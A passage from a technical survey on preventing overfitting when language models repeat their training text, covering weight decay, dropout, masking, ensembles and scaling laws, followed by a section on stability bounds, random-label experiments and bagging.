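If a model is trained four times on the same 1 billion tokens and reaches the loss that 2.8 billion fresh tokens would give, the 3 billion repeated tokens are equivalent to 1.8 billion fresh ones, and η is 0.6. Chai and Xiong measured an η of 0.59 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.81 for a model with 59 million parameters trained on the same text.

A second pass is nearly as good as fresh text. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. Further passes are worth less, especially if the model has few training tokens per parameter. With eight passes and a total of 5 training tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens were worth nothing or did harm. With 300 tokens per parameter, they were still worth about 0.65. The number of passes at which η falls to one half is roughly

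2.7 · (D/N)^0.24,

where N is the number of parameters. This gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300.

Chai and Xiong also measured how much higher the loss is than with the same amount of fresh text. In bits per byte of text, the excess is about

0.02 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U.

For a model with 200 million parameters and 1 billion unique tokens, this comes to 0.004 for two passes and 0.066 for sixteen. Because z grows with N, larger models tolerate less repetition of a fixed text. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the best number of passes hardly changes.

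Changing only the order of the repeats, so that the model replayed one part of the text several times before moving to the next, also raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. All these measurements come from one fixed training recipe, so they describe overfitting before the regularisation is adjusted to suit the amount of repetition.

### Strong weight decay under repetition

Kim and colleagues made this adjustment for models trained on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. At the usual decay strength of 0.1, the loss of a model with 300 million parameters fell over the first passes through the text and then rose. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

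They then tuned the decay strength, the learning rate and the number of passes together:

| Parameters | Best decay strength λ | Best number of passes | Best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 0.003 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 0.001 |

The best decay strengths were 8 to 32 times the usual value. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of λ = 3.2, a weight that receives no gradient falls to 37% of its size in about 310 steps, compared with 33,000 steps at the typical settings for large language models.

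With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, much as the theorem on the optimal ridge penalty describes for linear regression. It closely followed the curve

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions. The curve gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Its floor of 3.43 is an estimate of what an infinitely large model could reach with tuned decay, compared with 3.75 for the best recipe without strong decay. The estimate extrapolates from four model sizes, although repeating the runs with other random seeds changed such floors by at most 0.02.

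Later experiments agree that the best decay strength rises with repetition. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), even a model with 30 million parameters needed a λ as high as 1.6 when it repeated its text many times. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of text, model size and passes. They found that the best λ is roughly proportional to

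N^0.40 · R^0.66 / U^0.87.

Doubling the number of passes therefore raises the best λ by 58%, and doubling the amount of unique text lowers it by 45%. The 45% drop is close to the 50% given by Wang and Aitchison's rule. Baron and colleagues used the optimiser Muon and their own way of scaling the decay, so their values of λ are not useful elsewhere, though the exponents may be.

Strong weight decay seems to matter much less when training continues from an existing model. Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and weight decay didn't help. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) likewise reports only a minimal and noisy effect from tuning weight decay. These models start from weights already trained on much more text, which may make them less prone to overfitting.

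### Overfitting as a term in the scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Researchers fit it to many small training runs and use it to plan large ones. The standard version, known as the Chinchilla law, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. The law treats every token as new, so it predicts that more training always lowers the loss.

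Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P · (R − 1) · N/U.

Repeated tokens count as fresh ones in the third term, so it keeps falling with every pass. The new overfitting term grows with every extra pass, and faster for a large model or a small text. The loss therefore falls at first, then rises once the overfitting term grows faster than the third term shrinks. With a single pass, R − 1 is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

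The coefficient P measures how strongly a training recipe overfits for a given amount of repetition. Lovelace and colleagues fitted it to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and up to 16 passes. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered P by about 70%. At the original P, a model with twice as many parameters as unique tokens has an overfitting penalty of 8P after five passes. With P reduced by 70%, the model reaches that penalty after about 14 passes.

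In a more flexible version of the law, the penalty grows faster than linearly with the number of extra passes, but the simple version has roughly the right form. Chai and Xiong, using a different optimiser, found that the penalty for repetition is nearly proportional to the same quantity, (R − 1)N/U.

Strong decay has a price. On fresh text, λ = 1.0 gave a higher loss than λ = 0.1 at every level of computing power. It pays off only when there is enough repetition for the reduced overfitting to outweigh this cost. Lovelace and colleagues used their law to predict where this happens, and then trained new models with the size and number of passes that the law recommended for each λ. The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better:

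| Unique tokens | Training operations | Perplexity with λ = 0.1 | Perplexity with λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
| 500 million | 10 × 10¹⁸ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 30 × 10¹⁸ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

The law predicted that the two settings would perform equally at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations for the smaller text and 10 × 10¹⁸ for the larger one. They did perform similarly at those points, and strong decay was clearly better beyond them. With 250 million tokens and λ = 0.1, doubling the computation from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10 × 10¹⁸ operations made the model slightly worse.

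These comparisons used the same learning rate for both values of λ. Because the product of the learning rate and λ determines how fast the weights change direction, retuning the learning rate might remove some of the harm on fresh text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the λ with the lowest pre-training loss can be either the usual 0.1 or a higher value, depending on how the model is trained.

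### Small batches as a partial substitute

The need for strong weight decay also depends on the batch size. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, decay strength and number of passes for each batch size. The lowest loss on new text was 3.124 with 512 sequences per batch, reached after 8 passes, and 2.977 with 64 sequences, reached after 20.

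Late in training, the large batches gave a lower training loss but a higher loss on new text, so they overfitted more. Min attributes the advantage of small batches largely to their noisier gradients. Below 64 sequences per batch, the loss on new text rose again because the many extra steps led to overfitting despite the noise. With 64 sequences per batch, the decay strength λ that was best after one pass, 0.3, remained best throughout. Tuning λ mattered more for large batches and for smaller amounts of text.

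Training usually joins documents into sequences of fixed length. In Min's experiments, joining them in a new order on every pass also lowered the best loss, from 3.124 to 3.064 with large batches but only from 2.977 to 2.971 with small ones. The two sources of variation, reordering and small batches, therefore help less together than their separate effects would suggest.

Training with small batches is slow, however, because it takes more sequential steps. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained this way on 10 trillion unique tokens, would need more than 20 years to approach its best loss. Strong weight decay doesn't require small batches, so it is likely to remain useful.

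### Dropout on repeated text

Dropout also becomes useful once text repeats. Xue and colleagues trained T5, a model that learns to fill in missing passages, either once on about 34 billion tokens or 256 times on 134 million. They measured how often it predicted the missing tokens correctly:

| Training text | Accuracy without dropout | Accuracy with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 64.5% | 63.6% |
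| Repeated 256 times | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout made the model worse when it was trained on fresh text but better when it was trained on repeated text, where it recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost to repetition. Larger models needed higher dropout rates. For the largest model, with about 2.8 billion parameters, rates of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best. At a rate of 0.1, its accuracy still declined slightly late in training.

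Dropout doesn't have to be active from the start. In one experiment, Xue and colleagues switched it on after about 32,000 of 524,000 steps. The model learned faster at first than one with dropout throughout, and ended about as well. This schedule is the reverse of early dropout, and it makes sense if the purpose is to prevent overfitting, which becomes a problem only after several passes over the same text.

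Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, compared dropout with weight decay in a model with 600 million parameters, which read 3 billion tokens 120 times. With standard settings, the loss on new text began to rise after about 28 passes. They tested each model on six sets of questions about language and common sense:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
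|---|---|
| Standard training, λ = 0.1 | 46.83% |
| Standard training with random input masking | 47.98% |
| Weight decay with λ = 0.5 | 49.95% |
| Dropout rate of 0.1 in the fully connected blocks | 51.30% |

Dropout's effect depends on which layers it is applied to. A rate of 0.1 in the attention layers, where the model combines information from different tokens, stopped the loss from rising but barely improved the test scores. In the fully connected blocks, rates of 0.1 and 0.3 both worked well, while 0.5 was too high.

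It is too early to conclude that dropout is better than weight decay, because the weight decay results were still improving at λ = 0.5, the highest value tried, and Kim and colleagues found optimal values above that for models of a similar size. It is also unclear how well the two methods combine. When Xue and colleagues added weight decay to dropout, their training run broke down numerically.

### Masking the input

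Random masking, called token dropout in an ordinary language model, hides some of the input tokens during training. The model still has to predict the same next tokens, but from incomplete preceding text. The gaps differ on every pass, so the model can't rely on recognising a passage it has memorised.

Interest in masking grew because of diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly masked tokens anywhere in a text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that these models consistently overtake ordinary ones when both train many times on the same limited text. Adding noise to the inputs or weights of the ordinary models helped, but they still performed worse than the diffusion models.

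Much of this gap came from weak regularisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. With weight decay of λ = 0.1, the ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and the diffusion model 3.60. Strong decay lowered these losses to 3.42 and 3.48, and the ordinary model's perplexity fell from 48 to 31. A diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on its true value, so the losses under strong decay don't show which model is better.

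Masking lowered the loss further even with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on the sum of two losses, one for predicting the next token from the complete text and one for predicting it from the masked text. The loss fell by about 0.006 in a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 (from 3.347 to 3.317) in one with 1.4 billion. The gain appeared at every model size and with all five random seeds. They estimate that it is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but the second loss requires extra computation at every step.

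How much to mask depends on the method. Gao and colleagues found that masking 10% of the tokens didn't fully prevent overfitting, while masking 30% or 50% did. Drawing a new masking rate between 0 and 100% for each sequence gave the best long-run results, although learning was slower at first.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, continued training existing models on a small set of mathematical texts mixed with general text. Accuracy peaked after about 50 passes over the mathematical texts and then fell sharply. The loss on easily predicted tokens stayed near zero, while the loss on hard ones fell and then rose. They therefore proposed masking only the easily predicted tokens and increasing the masking gradually, so that it doesn't slow early learning. They report better results than with ordinary dropout or weight decay in models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

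### Does the penalty itself prevent overfitting?

D'Angelo and colleagues claim that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, but their single-pass language models hardly overfitted. Models trained on repeated text do overfit, and strong weight decay reduces this overfitting. Faster optimisation can't fully explain the reduction, because weight decay of λ = 1.0 raised the loss on fresh text in Lovelace and colleagues' experiments.

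Weight decay could still reduce overfitting indirectly, through its effect on the training run. D'Angelo and colleagues argued that it helps image classifiers by maintaining the noise in training. If so, the extra noise from small batches should make strong decay less necessary, which is consistent with Min's finding that small batches reduce the need for it.

Another of Min's results suggests a more direct effect. Most weights in a transformer feed into normalisation layers, which cancel much of the effect of shrinking them. The last matrix, which produces the scores for the next token, usually comes after the final normalisation, so shrinking it makes the model less confident and limits the loss from confident mistakes on new text. Min used the same matrix for the model's inputs and its final scores. This alone changed nothing, but applying weight decay to the shared matrix lowered the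 loss from 2.971 to 2.946.

The gain is small, and decay may also have changed how fast this matrix learned. Comparing different values of λ can't show whether the gain came from the penalty itself or from the change in learning speed. A better test would run Kosson and colleagues' experiment on repeated text, holding the size of the weights fixed and directly setting how fast their direction changes. If overfitting were still as low as with strong decay, the penalty itself would be unnecessary. For now, "never" is too strong a conclusion for language models that train repeatedly on the same text.

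### What an ensemble adds

Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models, can reach a lower loss than any single model they obtained by tuning weight decay. They trained several models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the text. Curves fitted to their results level off at a loss of 3.34 for an unlimited number of such models and 3.43 for a single regularised model of unlimited size. An ensemble of three models already had a loss below 3.43, so its advantage doesn't depend on extrapolating the ensemble curve.

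Weight decay likely removes some of the true signal along with the noise, as ridge regression does. Averaging several models reduces the errors that differ between them without losing signal, but it can't remove the errors they all share from learning on the same limited text.

This also implies that the members of an ensemble need less regularisation than a model used alone, as Kim and colleagues found. Training the members for more passes with weaker weight decay made each one overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's floor from 3.34 to 3.27. They estimated a floor of 3.17 if both the number and the size of the models grew without limit.

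Ensembles also make better use of additional computing power. Baron and colleagues found that, with fixed training settings, the best predicted loss on 100 million tokens fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ operations and then rose. Tuning the settings for each model lowered this minimum, and adding ensembles let the loss keep falling, to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and below 3.20 at 10²⁰.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) avoided wasting compute on training every member of an ensemble from scratch. They saved a copy of the model after every two passes through the text, raising the learning rate each time so that the copies would differ, and trained each new copy partly on the predictions of the one before. They tested this on heavily regularised models with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on 100 million tokens. An ensemble of eight models, each trained separately for 32 passes,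 reached a loss of 3.048. Their method reached 3.003 with the same total of 256 passes, and needed only about 56 passes to match the eight models.

A single model can keep most of the benefit of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated new text with an ensemble of eight models, which had a joint loss of 3.32, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this and the original text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, below both the 3.57 of the best regularised model of the same size and the estimated minimum of 3.43 for regularised models of any size. A small model can therefore represent a better solution than those found by training with tuned weight decay.

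### Why fresh text still matters

Regularisation reduces the amount of text needed to reach a given loss, but only by a limited factor. Kim and colleagues estimated how much more text the standard recipe would need to match each of their methods. The factor was 2.29 for tuned weight decay and 5.17 for large ensembles of large models, with each method at its estimated lowest loss. Without extrapolation, the factors were 2.09 for their best single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five.

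Xue and colleagues found that a model trained repeatedly on the same text with dropout still did worse, by 1.6 percentage points, than a model trained once on fresh text without dropout. They note that 256 passes over a small text is an extreme case, and that the gap would probably be smaller with more text and fewer passes. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, about 30% of the overfitting coefficient remained even with strong weight decay.

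Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion unique tokens and found similar gains, which suggests that the factors don't shrink quickly as the text grows. But Chinchilla, a large model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, almost 900 times as many, and assuming that the same factors hold at that scale is an extrapolation.

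## What can be proved about stability to changes in the training data

One can prove a limit on overfitting that holds for all data by bounding how much a trained model changes when one of its training examples changes. Such limits are simple and often useful for linear models with an L2 penalty, but for deep networks, the limits that hold for all data are too loose to explain why the networks do well on new examples.

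### From stability to error on new data

Researchers usually start from a definition in *Stability and Generalization* by Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002). A training method has uniform stability β if removing any one example from any training set changes the trained model's loss on any test example by at most β. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

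A small β limits overfitting. Suppose we draw n training examples at random, and let z be one of them. We also draw a new example z′ from the same source. We train one model on the original set and a second model on the set with z′ in place of z. The second model learned from z′ just as the first learned from z, so its average loss on z′ equals the average training error. The first model never saw z′, so its average loss on z′ is the average error on new data. The two models differ by one replaced example, so their losses on z′ differ by at most 2β. Therefore

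average error on new data − average training error ≤ 2β.

The number of weights doesn't appear in this argument, so it could in principle cover very large models.

The averages here run over many possible training sets. For a single training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where M is the largest possible loss. This is useful only if β is well below 1/√n.

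The definition doesn't suit a loss that counts mistakes, because β is then 1 if removing an example ever changes a predicted label and 0 otherwise. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore used a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the score in favour of the correct class rises from 0 to a chosen margin γ. If removing an example changes the scores by at most β, it changes this loss by at most β/γ, so a classifier that fits its training examples with a large margin has a stronger guarantee.

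### What an L2 penalty guarantees

Suppose that a method minimises the average training loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², and that the loss is a convex function of the prediction, meaning that it never curves downwards. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that

β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn).

Here σ is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the prediction, λ is the strength of the penalty, and n is the number of training examples. For a linear model f(x) = w·x, ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector w, and κ is the length of the longest possible input. The penalty has no factor of ½, so this λ is half the λ in (λ/2)‖w‖².

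The bound follows from the curvature of 2λ that the penalty adds in every direction. Removing one example changes the gradient of the average loss by at most σκ/n, so the minimum moves by at most σκ/(2λn). The loss on any example changes by at most σκ times the distance the weights move, which gives the bound σ²κ²/(2λn).

With σ = κ = 1 and 10,000 examples, λ = 0.01 gives β ≤ 0.005. The average gap between training error and error on new data is then at most 0.01. With λ = 0.000001, the bound on β is 50, which is uninformative if losses lie between 0 and 1.

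The guarantee for a single training set is much weaker. With λ = 0.01, M = 1 and a probability of 95%, it allows a gap of about 2.5, which is useless. Raising the penalty to λ = 1 reduces the allowed gap to 0.037. Later proofs have tightened this kind of bound considerably.

A larger λ makes the method more stable, but it also biases the fit towards zero, as in ridge regression. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a stable method has to accept a significant number of training errors. We can put the two effects into one formula. Let w* be any fixed weights that we would like to match. The method minimises the penalised loss, so its penalised training loss is no higher than that of w*. Adding the stability bound gives

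average error on new data ≤ error of w* + λ‖w*‖² + σ²κ²/(λn).

The second term accounts for bias and the third for instability. Their sum is smallest at λ = σκ/(‖w*‖√n), where it equals 2σκ‖w*‖/√n. If ‖w*‖ = 1 in the example above, the best λ is 0.01 and the sum is 0.02. If the good solution has weights ten times larger, the best λ is 0.001 and the sum is 0.2. The guarantee is therefore strong only when small weights can solve the problem well.

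### Why an L1 penalty gives no such guarantee

The L1 penalty, which sets some weights to exactly zero, can't give uniform stability. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) proved in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* that sparsity and stability are incompatible in general, and that the lasso is not stable.

Replacing a single training example can greatly change a lasso prediction, however many training examples there are. Suppose two thermometers in the same room both read 1 in every example except one, and the correct output is always 1. In the exception, the first thermometer reads 1 and the second reads 0. With the loss ½(f − y)² and an L1 penalty of strength 0.1, the lasso gives the first thermometer a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0. If we replace the exception with an example in which only the second thermometer reads 1, the weights swap, and the prediction for the input (1, 0)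 falls from 0.9 to 0.

An L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 0.1 gives each thermometer a weight of about 0.48. With 10,000 examples, the same replacement changes the prediction for (1, 0) by only about 0.0005. A stable method has to split the weight between inputs that carry the same information, which a sparse method cannot do because it has to put the weight on only one of them.

The lasso can still predict well on new data. If the thermometers nearly always agree, the choice between them hardly affects the average error. Uniform stability is enough to prevent overfitting, but it isn't necessary, because it must also hold for test inputs that almost never occur.

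### Stability of gradient descent

The guarantee for the L2 penalty doesn't carry over to deep networks, because their loss is not a convex function of the weights. Suppose two very different settings of the weights have penalised losses of 0.10000 and 0.10005. If individual losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one of 10,000 training examples can change each penalised loss by up to 0.0001, which is enough to reverse their order. A method that always finds the lowest penalised loss would then switch from one setting to the other.

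*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) therefore studies the steps of training instead of the minimum. It compares two runs of gradient descent that have the same starting weights and random choices, but whose training sets differ in one example. Each step uses one of the n training examples, drawn at random. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs and moves the runs apart by at most 2ηL, where η is the learning rate and L is the largest possible length of the gradient. Otherwise, both runs use the same example, and the step never moves them further apart if the loss is convex and η is at most 2 divided by the largest curvature. The same limit on η separates convergence from divergence in the simple model of a training run.

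Let ε be the largest change in expected loss from replacing one example, so that ε also limits the average gap. Adding up the steps gives

ε ≤ (2L²/n) · Σηₜ,

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data, 0.2 after ten and 1 after fifty.

With an L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the bound stops growing. Weight decay shrinks the distance between the two runs by the same factor 1 − ηλ as it shrinks the weights. This balances the growth when the distance is 2L/(λn), so

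ε ≤ 2L²/(λn)

however long training lasts. The proof keeps the weights within a fixed distance of zero, and L now includes the gradient of the penalty. For L = 1 and λ = 0.02, the bound is 0.01. This matches the figure from Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem for the same penalty.

For non-convex losses, a step on a shared example can move the runs apart. It can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηC, where C is the largest curvature. With η = 0.1 and C = 20, that is a factor of 3 per step, or about 59,000 in ten steps. Hardt and colleagues avoided such growth by requiring the learning rate to fall at least as fast as c/t, for some constant c. They also used the fact that the two runs are identical until they first draw the example that differs. This usually takes a substantial part of the first pass, and by then the learning rate is low. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that, apart from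 a constant factor, ε is at most

T^(q/(q+1)) / n, where q = cC

and T is the number of steps. The full bound, with L = c = 1 and 10,000 examples, comes to:

| Passes through the data | Largest curvature C = 1 | Largest curvature C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 33 |

A bound above 1 is uninformative, since the losses can't differ by more than 1. The bound therefore supports the title's advice to train for fewer steps, but it is informative for long training only if the curvature is low. The required schedule also lowers the learning rate much faster than schedules in common use. With c = 1, the rate falls to 0.0001 by the end of the first pass through the data.

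Weight decay improves the non-convex bound by replacing C with C − λ. If λ exceeded C, every shared step would bring the runs closer together. But a network trained at the edge of stability with a learning rate of 0.1 has a sharpness of about 20, and a λ of 0.0005 lowers this only to 19.9995. At such settings, weight decay barely improves the theorem's stability bound for a deep network.

### What theorems say about dropout

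Hardt and colleagues also proved a bound for dropout, which they modelled as setting random entries of the gradient to zero. If this reduces the average length of the gradient to a fraction s of its original length, the runs move apart by at most 2sηL when they draw the example that differs.

Standard dropout rescales the surviving signals, but the model leaves this out. If we divide the surviving gradient entries by 1 − p, where p is the dropout rate, each squared entry is on average 1/(1 − p) times as large as it would be without dropout, so s is no longer below 1. The improvement in the bound therefore comes from taking shorter steps, which a lower learning rate would also achieve.

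A more informative theorem comes from Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *To Drop or Not to Drop*. It uses the fact that dropout acts as a penalty on squared weights in a linear model. At a dropout rate of 0.5, this penalty gives the expected loss some upward curvature in every direction, even if all the training inputs point the same way. As with an L2 penalty, one example can then move the minimum only slightly. After T steps, replacing one example moves the weights by an average distance of at most a constant times

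(GB/Λ) · (√(log T / T) + 1/n),

if we treat one further ratio of data-dependent quantities as constant. G limits how fast the loss changes with the score, B limits the length of the inputs, and Λ is the smallest mean square of any single input over the training set, after removing whichever example lowers it most. With n² steps, the distance is of order 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 examples, that means 10,000 passes through the data.

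The theorem covers only models without hidden layers. The loss must also curve upwards by at least a fixed amount as the score changes, the weights must stay within a fixed convex set, and the learning rate must fall as 1/t. The dependence on Λ seriously weakens the bound for rare inputs. If an input records whether a word occurs in a document, its mean square is the fraction of documents that contain the word. A word found in one document in a thousand makes the bound at least 1,000 times larger than at Λ = 1. If a word occurs in only one training document, removing that document makes Λ zero and the bound infinite.

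Jain and colleagues also removed part of the training data and measured how much the test error changed. In logistic regression on newsgroup posts, dropout was more stable than a tuned L2 penalty, whether they removed posts at random or removed those closest to the decision boundary. In the second case, the advantage shrank rapidly once they removed more than half the data. The theorem probably can't explain this result, because the data had 22,178 input features and only about 700 training posts, so many words probably occurred only once.

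On house-price data, dropout again made linear regression more stable, but it gave a higher test error than an L2 penalty when little data was removed. In a network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained on MNIST, dropout improved both stability and accuracy compared with ordinary training. These experiments measure the average effect of removing many examples, which is a weaker test than uniform stability because a method could pass it and still be very sensitive to one particular example.

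Stability to a replaced example also matters for privacy. Differential privacy requires that replacing one person's data barely changes the probability of any outcome of training, so that the trained model reveals little about that person. Jain and colleagues showed that dropout's randomness is enough to provide differential privacy in one simple linear problem, if every input is active often enough. For the broader class of models in their theorem, they also had to add Gaussian noise to the trained weights.

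### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that these bounds face a more basic problem with deep networks. They replaced the label of every training image with a random class and trained standard networks with the same settings as before. Random labels contain no pattern that could help with new images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. On CIFAR-10, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, the results were:

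| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They could fit random labels even when Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise.

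Regularisation mostly failed to prevent memorisation. The Inception and fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels without regularisation, and about 90% with dropout and weight decay. AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay. With the true labels, weight decay changed test accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for keeping the gap between training and test error small.

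Memorising doesn't require a very large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of dimension d. The first d weights project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. Each of n hidden units then switches on at a different point along the line, just before one of the inputs. Working along the line, we can set each unit's outgoing weight to correct the output for the next input without changing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, about 103,000 weights are enough, while the networks in the experiments had more than a million.

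These results rule out uniform stability as an explanation for the small gap on true labels. The definition covers every training set, including those with random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network had a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, so the training method's ε for classification error must be about 0.9 or more. The same ε applies to true labels, so the resulting bound is too loose to explain the actual gap there of only 14 points. Bounds based only on the range of functions a network can represent fail for the same reason. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm does well on new data even though it doesn't choose from a simple class of functions.

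### Replies and later results

The regularisation in these experiments may have been too weak. A sufficiently strong penalty must prevent memorisation because it forces the weights towards zero, and AlexNet's failure to fit random labels suggests that the usual range is sometimes strong enough. Language models trained on repeated text needed weight decay up to 32 times the usual strength. The experiments show that ordinary amounts of regularisation can't explain the small gap, but they don't rule out a larger role for stronger regularisation.

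Another reply is that training itself favours simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with linear models. If gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, every step adds a multiple of a training input to them. It therefore reaches the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly, even without a weight penalty. But Zhang and colleagues cautioned that this doesn't explain why some architectures do better than others.

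A network that memorises its training labels can still learn something useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second because the networks had learned properties of the images themselves. Under other conditions it hindered the second stage because the later layers had become too specialised.

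The most direct response is to define stability in a way that depends on the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff had already defined weaker versions that average over training sets drawn from the actual source instead of taking the worst case. A method can be stable in this sense on true labels and unstable on random ones. However, a definition can be too weak to be useful. In the proof at the start of this section, the average change in the loss on z′ is exactly the gap we want to explain, so calling a method stable in that sense only restates that its gap is small. A useful theorem has to derive stability from something we can check separately. *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) takes this approach, with a less restrictive definition than uniform stability.

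The 2026 analysis of gradient descent with weight decay by Wang and colleagues brings in the data in a different way. It divides the space of inputs into cells, one around each training example, and splits the error on new data into three parts:

- The data error measures how far the label of each training example is from the correct outputs in the rest of its cell.
- The optimisation error measures how badly the network fits the training examples.
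- The prediction variation measures how much the network's output changes within a cell.

Wang and colleagues proved that each training step with weight decay multiplies an upper bound on the prediction variation by 1 − 2ηλ, apart from some remaining terms, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the shrinking part of the bound falls to 37% of its initial value in about 10,000 steps. The remaining terms are small only if the training gradient is small compared with λ, the penalised loss is already low, and each layer responds to rescaling in a nearly regular way.

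This approach can distinguish true labels from random ones. A random label gives no information about the correct outputs for nearby inputs, so the data error is large however the network is trained. But the bound is probably loose for photographs. If each cell contains the inputs closest to its training example, the data error is three times the squared error of copying the nearest training label. The bound then can't show that a network does better than copying, even though good image classifiers do. Other choices of cells might give a better bound.

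The theorem also assumes squared error, smooth activation functions and gradient descent on the full training set. To guarantee a low training error, it further assumes that the weights cannot shrink from their starting point towards zero without passing close to a perfect fit. Wang and colleagues describe their conclusions about delayed learning as qualitative mechanisms, not precise predictions for a given network.

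### Averaging over resampled data

Bagging makes any training method more stable, including one that memorises its training data. It trains many models on random subsamples of the training set and averages their predictions. In *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023) proved a stability guarantee for bagging that requires no assumptions about the model or the source of the data, and showed that no guarantee of this kind can be better by more than a constant factor.

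For predictions between 0 and 1, we can calculate such a guarantee directly. Suppose that each subsample contains a fraction r of the n training examples, drawn without replacement, and that we average over all possible subsamples. Because the individual predictions lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most ¼. This limited variation can't depend strongly on every one of the n examples. If we remove each training example in turn and record how much the averaged prediction for a fixed input changes, the root-mean-square change is at most

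½ · √(r / ((1 − r)(n − 1))).

With 10,000 examples and subsamples of half the data, this is 0.005. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee to changes in several examples at once. The guarantee doesn't cover the ensembles of language models described earlier, because their members all trained on the same text.

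This guarantee is weaker than uniform stability because it averages over the training examples, so a single example can still have a large effect. Suppose we apply bagging with r = 0.5 to networks that memorise random labels in ten classes. For a given training image, half of the networks have memorised its label and the others guess, so the averaged probability of that label is about 55%. If we remove the image from the training set, this falls to 10%. The predictions for most other images hardly change, which is enough to satisfy the guarantee. The averaged networks can therefore still overfit badly.

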